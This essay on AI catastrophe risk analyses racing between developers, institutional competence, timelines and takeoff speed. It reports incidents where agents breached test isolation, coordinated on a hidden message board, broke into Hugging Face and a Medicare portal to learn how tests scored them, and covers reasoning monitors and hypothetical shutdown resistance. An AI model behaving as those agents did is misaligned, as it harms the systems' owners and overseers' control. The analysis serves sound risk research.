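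Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes its commitments to delay depend on what rivals do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
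| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The first row resembles Armstrong and colleagues' third version, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It doesn't promise to, reasoning that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

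OpenAI's safety framework, updated in April 2025, has a similar clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

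These texts show that competition has weakened developers' promises about training and deployment, but not that anyone has yet deployed a system with weaker safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. Companies also have an interest in blaming competitors for changes they might have wanted anyway.

### Pauses after failures

OpenAI's behaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face is evidence against the simple view that developers never stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while to improve safety and security, although this put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a less careful rival could avoid.

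The pause delayed OpenAI's next model only briefly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development when a model has "Critical" abilities, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The episode shows that OpenAI will slow down, but because the company itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it doesn't show how much danger would make OpenAI stop.

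OpenAI now wants developers to agree on shared thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it also calls for government measures that change the incentives. This is roughly the remedy that follows from Tan's model, and it supports the view that competition makes long pauses harder.

There is less evidence that racing makes systems more misaligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, before disbanding the team in 2024. Even if accurate, these reports do not show that competition was the reason, or that the missing research would have made later AI systems better aligned. For this step, the argument rests mainly on theoretical models and on the plausible assumption that less alignment work produces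 worse-aligned systems.

The pressure to build is easier to document, at least in government documents. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the American AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" to win the race. But companies would have strong commercial reasons to build agents even without a foreign rival, so racing may affect how soon they build them more than whether they build them.

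### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

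An incident channel could help with correction, because each government might learn of a dangerous failure sooner and be less likely to mistake a runaway system for an attack. It would do little to reduce the loss each side expects from coming second. Earlier in November, Reuters reported that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. An agreement that met this condition would have to bind both countries, and each would need a way to check the other's compliance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous, so inspections would be safest alongside limits that both sides expect to hold.

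## Low civilizational competence

The sixth driver is low civilizational competence, which means that institutions such as governments, companies, courts and research communities are bad at noticing a danger, agreeing on it and acting in time. For example, two governments could agree to limit AI and still fail to notice a violation, or spend a year arguing about what to do. A society has to notice, agree and act to correct a problem, so if it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones, it corrects the problem only about half the time.

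Competence is different from race intensity. A world with a single AI developer would have no race, but that developer could still ignore signs of danger. Airlines compete hard, yet regulators ground unsafe aircraft and independent investigators examine crashes. The remedies also differ, since a warning may be enough for an inattentive company but may achieve nothing with a racing company that already knows the danger and fears its rivals more.

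### Effects on the four steps

Low civilizational competence has no clear effect on how soon companies build powerful AI agents. Weak oversight lets companies build them sooner, but slow permits and muddled planning can delay them.

Governments that overlook the danger fund little AI safety research, so developers have fewer methods to choose from. This makes misalignment somewhat more likely overall, but it hardly affects whether a given system develops misaligned goals, because a society's competence influences those goals only through the system's training. The same data and methods produce the same goals in a well-governed country as in a badly governed one.

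A developer's own attention matters more, because the developer can change the training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind most of July's attack. Agents in that run increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and training then reinforced this behavior. If staff had noticed this early, they could have changed what the training rewarded.

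Low competence affects the last two steps more directly. Legislators who don't understand the danger write weak rules for deployment, and regulators without experts cannot judge whether a company's safety case is sound. After a system fails, officials may treat the failure as an isolated fault, or recognise the problem only once the system has spread.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilizational competence is low. The probability of misalignment is 42% if competence is low and 38% if it isn't. For deployment, the probabilities are 80% and 50%, and for missed correction they are 70% and 30%. If the steps are otherwise independent, the probability that all three happen is 14.6%, compared with 13% from multiplying their overall probabilities. The figure would be 14.2% if competence had no effect on misalignment, so most of the increase comes from the dependence between deployment and missed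 correction.

### The argument from track record

Soares bases much of his pessimism about correction on the response to Covid-19. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks. He predicts that the world will neither end *gain-of-function* research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities to study them, nor keep the machinery for rapid vaccine production ready.

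He regards this research as very risky and of dubious benefit, and says that only a handful of academics defend it. AI has large benefits that everyone can see, and enormous businesses defend it. He argues that a civilization that cannot stop this research has little chance of making AI safe.

Kokotajlo made a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. He thought Carlsmith's reasons for optimism about AI would also have implied a low risk of nuclear war, because nations would build few weapons, accidents would lead to better safeguards, and leaders would back down in a crisis. But the history of close calls suggested to him that the risk had been well above 10% and that humanity had been lucky. He also considered nuclear weapons the easier problem, both because everyone knows they are dangerous, while a dangerous AI system might be a popular and profitable product, and because adding safeguards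 to a missile is technically easier than aligning an AI.

Both men chose cases they think are easier than AI, which makes their argument much stronger than a list of failures would be. Soares also describes how a failure might look from inside a company. A system drafts plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans no longer appear. The staff who object have little influence, and others dismiss the problem by saying the system was too stupid to know better.

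Near-misses are hard to interpret. If each of ten nuclear crises had a 10% chance of leading to war, the world would avoid war in all ten 35% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, it would do so 90% of the time. Survival is therefore less than three times as likely at the lower risk, which is too small a difference to show whether leaders were competent or lucky. Hand-picked examples of failure are also weak evidence, because someone looking for them could find plenty even in a fairly competent world.

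### Responses differ by problem

Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power, even though they were far smaller disasters than Covid. He also expected people to react much more strongly to a vivid threat to their own lives. He thought that if the head of an AI company saw a system planning to kill all humans, the company would do much more than retrain it. He was less sure about subtler signs of bad intentions.

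He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it. He could easily picture research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centres. Soares granted that such an event might be enough, but doubted it would happen, because few systems would be capable of that much harm but not more. The two therefore disagree partly about which warnings will come, as Carlsmith and Kokotajlo did over short timelines.

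The argument that self-preservation will make leaders act is strongest when the danger is obvious. Nobody could expect to survive a hostile superintelligence, so leaders have more reason to fear one than they had to fear Covid, which most of them could expect to survive. But they have to believe in the danger before it can frighten them, and the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe may be the ones that look safe.

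Some forms of incompetence could lower the risk. Carlsmith mentions suspicion of strange new technologies, intense regulation and fierce reactions to small accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars. He also expects long delays before anyone uses advanced AI at scale, mostly because of bureaucracy and other friction rather than wisdom about alignment. If low competence made deployment less likely in the numerical example, with the 80% and 50% swapped, deployment and missed correction would occur together three percentage points less often than if they were independent, instead of three points more often.

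### One trait or several

If reactions depend so much on the problem, "civilizational competence" may not be a single driver. A society could regulate products well but respond badly to emergencies, or handle pandemics well but software badly. Its record on Covid would then be weak evidence of how it would handle AI, and good deployment rules would be weak evidence that it could correct a failure.

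Suppose one kind of competence affects deployment and another affects correction, each with a 50% chance of being low. If the two always match, deployment and missed correction happen together three percentage points more often than if they were independent, as before. The excess falls to 1.5 points if they match three quarters of the time, and to zero if they match half the time.

There are reasons to expect some match in competence across the steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats preventing a catastrophe separately from recovering from one, but warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A government short of technical experts will probably write worse rules and handle emergencies worse. But different agencies, companies and professions deal with different dangers, and their habits can vary a great deal, as three cases from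 2026 show.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team found an agent using an improvised message board and also found other cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They repaired the server that the agents had overloaded, which also accidentally wiped the message board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and three days later they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

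OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Much of the failure therefore came from OpenAI not using or passing on what it already had.

Hugging Face, the victim, did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, and that it connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day.

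The early disclosures from Hugging Face and OpenAI also differed in how much detail they gave, as Forlini (2026) noted at the end of July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after admitting its involvement.

METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The report therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than why people took so long to notice it.

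OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any important removals. METR acknowledges that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting. One critic in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked that investigators get the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

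OpenAI did act once it understood the problem. It paused some training, and it now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. One of METR's investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adding that it might be the last one people get.

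### California's lawsuit

The government took longer to act. California announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company admitted its role. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of it for weeks. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

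The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's August account says its own alert revealed it. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

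*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it gives little reassurance about the industry.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a state can act without waiting for a new AI law. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged violations. The suit shows that officials noticed the danger and reacted, but until a court rules, it doesn't show that they can correct it.

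### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 19 June while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

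OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness by 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

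The public learned of the breach later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

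OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it, while the Australian government took about two weeks to make it public. But Services Australia also has a poor record of reporting breaches promptly. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, compared with OpenAI's four weeks.

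This is some evidence that competence is a lasting trait, since the audit covered seven years. It is also evidence against the trait being very general, since the same agency that was slow to report its own breaches confirmed this weakness within five days.

### The lattice-cryptography results

In November 2026, experts had to judge a danger that an unreleased Claude model had discovered. The model had found a quantum method for attacking some of the mathematical problems underlying lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids. Several new standards use lattice cryptography to protect data from future quantum computers.

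Anthropic privately shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, they published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The assessment found that breaking the current American standards using these results would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical.

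CIRG still took the result seriously, because the method exploits structure that the standards also contain and the panel expects somebody to improve it soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and design systems so that they can replace a broken component quickly. It also urged standards bodies to prepare alternatives based on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

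The public discussion was also fairly calm, despite days of rumours about a "bombshell". Otto (2026) told readers in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the research was not a reason to worry. Within about two and a half weeks, experts had noticed the problem, largely agreed on its size and published advice.

Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more urgent problem in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, reported them to the American government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards. The two companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The public again learned late, but this delay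 was a deliberate precaution, so the time before disclosure is by itself a poor measure of competence.

### Comparing the responses

| | Hugging Face | Medicare | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI saw signs in late May but understood them only in July | OpenAI found the breach after almost eight weeks | Anthropic found the weakness through research, before any harm |
| Disclosure | Victim after about five days, OpenAI after ten | OpenAI told the agency four weeks after documenting the breach | Anthropic told experts two weeks before publication |
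| Action | Training pause and new monitoring within weeks, lawsuit after four months | Taskforce and review, law planned for 2027 | Expert advice on the day of publication |

Incentives explain part of the difference. Anthropic could expect praise for announcing an impressive discovery, while OpenAI had to admit that its own systems had attacked somebody, which exposed it to lawsuits. Cryptographers have also long attacked each other's designs and broadly agree on what counts as a break, while AI developers are still working out when an agent's misbehaviour is serious enough to report.

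The lattice results were also an easier test of whether people would act, because the main advice was to continue a change already under way and nobody had to halt a profitable project. Most organisations still have to finish the change.

One success and one partial failure are weak evidence about whether competence is a single trait. Suppose that if it is, a civilization has an even chance of being competent or incompetent, and that a competent one handles each problem well 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time. If competence is instead specific to each problem, suppose every response has an independent 50% chance of going well. The combination of a success on cryptography and a failure on rogue agents then has a probability of 16% under the single-trait view and 25% under the problem-specific view, so someone who began undecided should end up about 61% confident in the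 problem-specific view. The Medicare breach adds little evidence, because the same company was at fault as in the Hugging Face attack and the causes overlapped.

None of these events was a catastrophe in progress. The lattice attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has, so experts had time to think. At Hugging Face, much of the agents' activity ended when their test runs did, and OpenAI could stop the rest once it knew about it. A system that copied itself and resisted shutdown would have spread during the eight days between the first break-in and OpenAI's alert. It would also have frightened people far more, and they might have acted within hours instead of months. The events of 2026 show how institutions behave when a mistake is embarrassing or expensive, and Carlsmith's hope depends on institutions behaving very differently when a mistake could kill everyone.

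## How the drivers affect one another

A fierce race and weak institutions would probably be worse together than either alone, so the total risk depends on how often such drivers coincide. Suppose two drivers are each present half the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 40% with both, 10% with one and 2% with neither. If the drivers are independent, the overall probability is 15.5%. It rises to 18.3% if each is present in 75% of the futures where the other is, and falls to 12.8% if each is present in only 25% of them.

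These totals differ only because the two drivers together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Each alone adds eight percentage points to the 2%, so if the effects simply added, the probability with both would be 18%, and the overall figure would be 10% however often they coincided.

### Short timelines and fast takeoff

Kokotajlo expected that if AI arrived early, it would improve quickly afterwards. Early arrival would suggest that developers only had to make existing kinds of systems larger, and they could then make them larger still. Carlsmith doubted that further scaling would bring such quick improvement, because it might be enough to produce some APS systems without soon producing systems that are far better than people at nearly everything, including tasks that take months or have little training data.

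Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a more general reason to expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. The easier it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller the gap can be between that AI and AI that can do a fifth of those tasks. Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year. With a median of 10³¹ operations, he would have said 40%. On this view, easy AI progress makes both a short timeline and a fast takeoff more likely, without the first causing the second.

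The timing of an AI takeoff may also affect what it depends on. AI can improve its own software quickly, but designing better chips takes longer, and building more chip factories takes longest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that AI will probably automate the faster processes first. An early takeoff would then depend mostly on software, and a late one more on factories.

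The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 shows a correlation of this kind. In 17% of its simulations, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the last. The share is higher, though still a minority, at 35% of the simulations in which AI outperforms the best human programmers by 2027. Part of the correlation comes from the group's decision to make fast progress in coding go with fast progress in research taste. The rest arises because some settings make automation more helpful both before and after AI takes over coding.

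### Hardware overhang

Kokotajlo has since questioned the correlation in his own group's model. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because a lot of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach the critical level would probably use it inefficiently, leaving much room for improvement. This is the worry about a *hardware overhang*, which McAleese defines as an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists such an overhang as one of three routes to a very rapid takeoff, along with AI that quickly develops faster hardware or smarter software.

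A deliberate pause could create such an overhang. In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

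The size of this effect is very uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), 100 times as much computing power makes research only ten times as fast, compared with 25 times as fast in Forethought's calculation. By Gan's equations, a laboratory that paused for a year and then went back to its usual division of chips would finish an 18-month takeoff in about 11 months. After a two-year pause, it would take six and a half months.

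Gan's model also shows that developers could use an overhang for safety. After a year's pause, a laboratory could repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it put all its spare chips into safety research and served no customers in the meantime, it would face an 8% probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, compared with 75% at full speed. But somebody would have to stop the laboratory from using the spare chips to go faster.

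Whether a late arrival goes with a slow or a fast takeoff therefore depends on why AI is late.

| Why AI arrives late | Likely takeoff |
|---|---|
| Every improvement is difficult and expensive | Slower |
| People hold back software while chips accumulate | Faster |
| AI is of little help to researchers until it is nearly complete | Faster |

The last row follows from comparing futures in which the final goal is equally hard to reach. In a gradual takeoff, AI starts helping researchers earlier, so they reach the goal sooner. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter in this way delays full automation by three years. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off* makes the same argument, but a reader pointed out that the result depends on what one holds fixed. If AI gets halfway to the goal in the same year in both futures, the gradual takeoff can finish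 later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the overhang to argue for building AI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case without fully endorsing it. The case is that developing AI now would use up hardware as it becomes available, and that an extra month during takeoff is worth more than one beforehand because researchers can then study very powerful systems. The argument works only if developers are already using most of the hardware they could get. If they could still multiply their spending when takeoff began, there would be a large overhang despite the short timeline.

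### Race intensity, timelines and takeoff

Competition can speed up AI development by attracting money. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. At the time, the world spent roughly $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. Competitors who believed that estimate would have had good reason to spend far more. The belief that AI is close can in turn intensify competition, so competition and short timelines may reinforce each other.

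Racing probably shortens timelines, but progress speeds up proportionally less than spending grows. Davidson notes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work, and that new experts and chip factories take years to become productive.

How much a race speeds up takeoff depends on when it raises investment. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if investment will reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier does not change the top speed. Otherwise, more investment makes takeoff much faster. A race may therefore have no effect on takeoff speed if investment is already at its maximum, but a race that starts during takeoff could increase the speed a lot.

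Takeoff speed also affects the race. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* points out that in a fast enough takeoff, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. A government that expected this would be desperate not to come second. But once the leader was that far ahead, it would have won the race and could slow down. In a slower takeoff, rivals have less to fear from a short delay, but they stay in the race for years, under constant commercial pressure to deploy doubtful systems.

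Whether governments race depends on how fast a takeoff they *expect*. If they wrongly expect a slow one, they may hardly race before a fast one begins. This weakens the link between racing and how fast AI actually improves.

An overhang can restart a race that an agreement had stopped. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. As computing power grows during the pause, the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so both countries must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, paying for it stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A pause can therefore lengthen timelines and calm a race at first, then make both a fast takeoff and a new race more likely if it breaks down.

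### Alignment difficulty and competence

Carlsmith thought that intrinsic alignment difficulty and the quality of society's response were largely independent. The most plausible causal link between them is that visible difficulty makes people respond better. If systems keep misbehaving in public, voters and officials may demand tests they would otherwise have ignored, and their better response would partly offset the difficulty. Hidden failures have no such effect, however hard alignment is. But Tan argues that even serious accidents will fail to slow a winner-take-all race, because they do not change the reward for being first. In the RAND model that Tan disputes, there is more room for restraint before a race has begun, so visible failures may help most if they come early.

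Alignment difficulty may also depend on timelines, with alignment being easier if advanced AI arrives early. Current models learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. Forethought's note on timelines suggests that this could make them unusually easy to align, compared with systems that learn from scratch to win strategy games. Advanced AI will probably use current methods if it arrives soon, but developers may have moved on to more dangerous methods if it takes decades.

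More time could also make institutions more competent. According to the same note, governments will probably be more familiar with AI after another ten or twenty years and have better tools for making decisions, though AI-generated misinformation could make agreement harder. Competence also affects racing, because governments that cannot check each other's promises have more reason to hurry.

### Larsen's remark

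Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote Plan A, wrote of Carlsmith's six premises that "everything else is downstream of timelines". He also thought that the last steps before catastrophe, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, were closely tied to the shape of takeoff.

His first claim is true of the steps in a limited sense, because nobody can deploy a system before somebody can build it. It is false of the drivers. Racing helps to determine timelines, and easy AI progress causes both short timelines and fast takeoff. The date of arrival has no effect on how hard it is to align a given kind of system. The following diagram shows the main connections, with each arrow meaning "makes more likely":

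- Easy AI progress → short timelines and fast takeoff
- Short timelines → small hardware overhang → slow takeoff
- Race intensity → short timelines
- Expectation of a fast takeoff → race intensity
- Short timelines → low competence → race intensity
- Short timelines and fast takeoff → high capability level at a given date
- Visible alignment failures → better institutional response (uncertain)

Larsen's claim about takeoff does better. In the earlier example of repeated repairs, people failed to correct a problem 70% of the time in a four-month takeoff and 12% of the time in a two-year one. Suppose the four-month takeoff has a probability of 17% overall and 35% if timelines are short, using shares from the AI Futures Project's simulations. Learning that timelines are short then raises the probability that people fail to correct the problem from 22% to 32%, while learning that takeoff is fast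 raises it to 70%. If timelines affect correction mainly through takeoff, a forecaster who wants to know whether people will correct a failure should ask about takeoff directly. That would still leave out how competent the people are and whether a race stops them from acting.

### Double counting

Connected drivers make it easy to count the same effect twice. Suppose that racing matters only because it shortens timelines, that half of all futures have a race, and that timelines are short in 80% of those futures and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that misalignment and missed correction each have a probability of 60% if timelines are short and 30% if they are long, and are otherwise independent. Both then happen in 22.5% of futures, about 2.3 percentage points more than if they were unrelated.

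Each step is also more likely with a race, at 54% compared with 36% without one, but only because a race is more likely when timelines are short. A forecaster who adds this difference to the effect of timelines counts that effect twice. Each step then gets a probability of 69% when there is a race and timelines are short, and 21% when neither is true. The joint probability rises to 24.9%. Its excess over independence is now 4.7 points, twice what it should be, even though the overall probability of each step is still 45%.

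The remedy is to compare futures with the same timelines and ask whether a race still makes a difference. It probably does, because a developer can deploy a doubtful system to beat a rival no matter when AI arrives. Only this remaining effect should be attributed to racing. Likewise, Kokotajlo's argument about early arrival already includes a faster takeoff, so accepting his estimate and then raising it for takeoff speed would count takeoff twice.

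Capability level fails this test most clearly. A forecaster who knows when AI reaches the dangerous level and how fast it improves afterwards can largely work out its level on any later date. What remains unknown is mostly which skills the systems have. Timelines and takeoff are related, but the relation can run in either direction, so neither can replace the other. The arguments therefore support five separate drivers: timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty, race intensity and civilizational competence.

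## Real dependence or general mood in forecasters' estimates

The case for these drivers rests mostly on arguments about how AI would develop. Forecasters' estimates offer a separate but ambiguous check. If the drivers link the steps, people who think misalignment is likely should often think missed correction is likely too, but the same pattern would appear if forecasters differed only in *general mood*, an overall optimism or pessimism that affects every estimate.

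### Correlation between people

Forecasters can all believe that two steps are strongly linked without their estimates showing any correlation. Suppose a hundred forecasters all think the same driver has a 50% chance of being present, and that each step has a probability of 80% with it and 20% without it. Each forecaster then gives each step 50% and both steps together 34%. Their answers are identical, so there are no differences to correlate.

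Fifty gloomy forecasters might give each of two steps an 80% probability and fifty cheerful ones might give each 20%, with everyone treating the steps as independent. The two estimates would still be perfectly correlated across forecasters. The gloomy forecasters would give both steps together 64%, and the cheerful ones 4%.

The average of 64% and 4% is again 34%. Someone with no idea which group to trust should give the same probability that both steps hold as believers in the driver do, because of the shared evidence discussed earlier. The gloomy and cheerful forecasters can each multiply their own two estimates without error, but a believer in the driver who did so would get 25% instead of 34%.

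Forecasters can also agree on how a common cause affects the steps but disagree about whether it is present. If they all think a fast takeoff would make several steps more likely, those who expect a fast takeoff will give higher estimates for those steps than those who expect a slow one. The estimates for different steps are then correlated across forecasters because of a link that they all believe in.

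### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Their totals ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%. Lifland's estimates look like a more pessimistic version of Carlsmith's. He agreed with Carlsmith on the first and last premises but gave higher probabilities for the four in between, for a total of 30%.

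A 2023 analysis looked for this pattern across the reviewers. Its author converted each probability to log odds, a scale that spreads out values close to 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations among the six premises, 13 were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

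The correlations are not independent, however, because they all come from the same few people. Suppose the reviewers differed in a single trait, and a coin toss decided for each premise whether this trait raised or lowered their estimates. All 15 correlations would be positive whenever all six tosses came up the same, which happens one time in 32, compared with one time in 32,768 if the correlations were independent.

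The sample is also only eleven people, so a single correlation has to be above about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The author left out one anonymous reviewer and had to invent some of Soares's numbers, because Soares had merged the premises into three. The author split each of Soares's two 95% figures into equal factors, which gave 97.5% for the second and third premises and 98.3% for each of the last three.

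This makes Soares extremely and almost equally pessimistic about five premises, and one such reviewer can create a correlation alone. If ten reviewers' estimates for two premises were uncorrelated, adding an eleventh reviewer whose estimates were three standard deviations above the average on both would produce a correlation of 0.45.

The author admitted most of this, wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way, and advised readers to put almost no trust in it. The result reasonably illustrates how reviewers' estimates could move together, but it is very weak evidence that they do.

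A correlation between reviewers would also not reveal a bias that they all share. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing of the premises lowers everyone's estimates, because readers tend to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which *no* developer deploys a system that would. If he is right, every reviewer underestimated several premises for the same reason.

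### Rules of thumb and deference

The analysis suggests two reasons why people underestimate how strongly the premises are linked. One is that a few general rules of thumb influence many of their estimates. Someone who thinks important changes often come suddenly will expect both that alignment methods will stop working as AI improves and that AI could take over quickly. Someone who thinks society gives in to strong incentives will expect companies both to build risky agents and to deploy them.

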